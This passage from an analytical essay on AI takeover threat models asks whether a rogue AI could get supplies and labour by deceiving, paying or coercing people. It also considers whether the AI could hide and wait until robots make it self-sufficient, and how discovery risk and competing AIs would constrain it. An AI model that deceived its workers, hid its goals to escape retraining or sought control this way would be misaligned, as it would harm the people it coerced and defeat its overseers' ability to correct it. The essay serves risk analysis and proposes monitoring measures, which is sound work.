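Most of these people would not need to know that they were working for an AI system. Engineers go to a power station because the company pays them, and they would presumably keep going if an AI secretly gained control of the company. A reader of Understanding AI pointed to Amazon's warehouses, where workers already follow a machine's instructions to take items off shelves and pack them. They could send a rogue AI whatever it ordered without noticing.

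Lee replied to another reader that building an army this way would be much harder. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Skilled workers would realise that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need a port and an airport before anyone could start building factories, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war also needs heavy weapons.

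The two arguments are compatible. People could be deceived for years into keeping existing industry going, because that requires nothing unusual of them. But creating a new arms industry would require many people to do strange things, and they would notice.

If an AI can pay or deceive people into working for it, the supply objection doesn't apply as long as the economy works. But the AI can't release a pandemic or cause long blackouts without losing its workforce, so this method suits an AI that wants control much better than one that wants people dead.

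Relying on coerced human labour has different weaknesses. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* accepts that an AI could rule the world without any robots by enslaving people. The AI would need armed force first, and the enslaved workers would be running the power stations, which would give them an obvious way to fight back. Lee could imagine AI making every decision and people following its instructions through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

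In all these cases the AI relies on other people's supplies, as the Japanese army did in Malaya and tried but failed to do at Imphal. People could strike, sabotage equipment or cut the power once they understood whom they were working for. These actions would threaten the AI less as more work was automated. Cotra worries most about the stage when an AI would need only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then rely on a small group of willing defectors or people it had coerced.

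### Waiting

Most of the armies in the earlier sections had a limited time before the enemy mobilised or their food ran out. An AI system that people still maintain has no such deadline, because its developers pay for its electricity and replace its chips. If companies also build robots and automate their factories for profit, the system will need less human labour without having to do anything itself.

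The critic of the small start thought a successful takeover would probably look like this. He compared it to the rise of Stalin, who spent years forming and breaking alliances from a post he already held inside the party. Others, such as Trotsky, had handled the logistics. A defender of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* wrote in the comments on it that there would be "no hurry" after a takeover either.

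AI systems that can't survive without people could put off breaking with them until they are self-sufficient, which is a good answer to the claim that this dependence rules out a break. But waiting doesn't make the missing robots and factories appear any sooner, so the systems would have to wait as long as Cotra's forecast or Lee's implies.

Waiting is safe only if nobody finds out. Suppose a hidden AI system has a 10% chance of discovery each year. Its chance of staying hidden is 35% for ten years, but only about half a percent for fifty. If the yearly risk is 2%, those chances rise to 82% and 36%. These risks are invented, but they show why the length of the wait matters. If Lee is right about the robots, only a very well-hidden system could safely wait. Its developer might also retrain or retire it without suspecting anything.

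Competition is the other risk. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* describes an AI that secretly takes over one country, rules through human puppets and has robots build more robots there, which by the post's estimate might take about a year. During that year, other AI systems could take over other countries. The first country would also be most vulnerable to attack then, because its new industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide. The post suggests building underground, but an underground base gets no sunlight, so it would lose the independent power supply that made the small start plausible.

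An AI system could avoid the need for secrecy by letting companies build the robots openly, as in *AI 2027*. It would then depend on people continuing to want the robots, and governments could see how far automation had gone. Cotra's proposed map of AI production would help by showing each year how many people the AI systems still needed and which jobs those people did.
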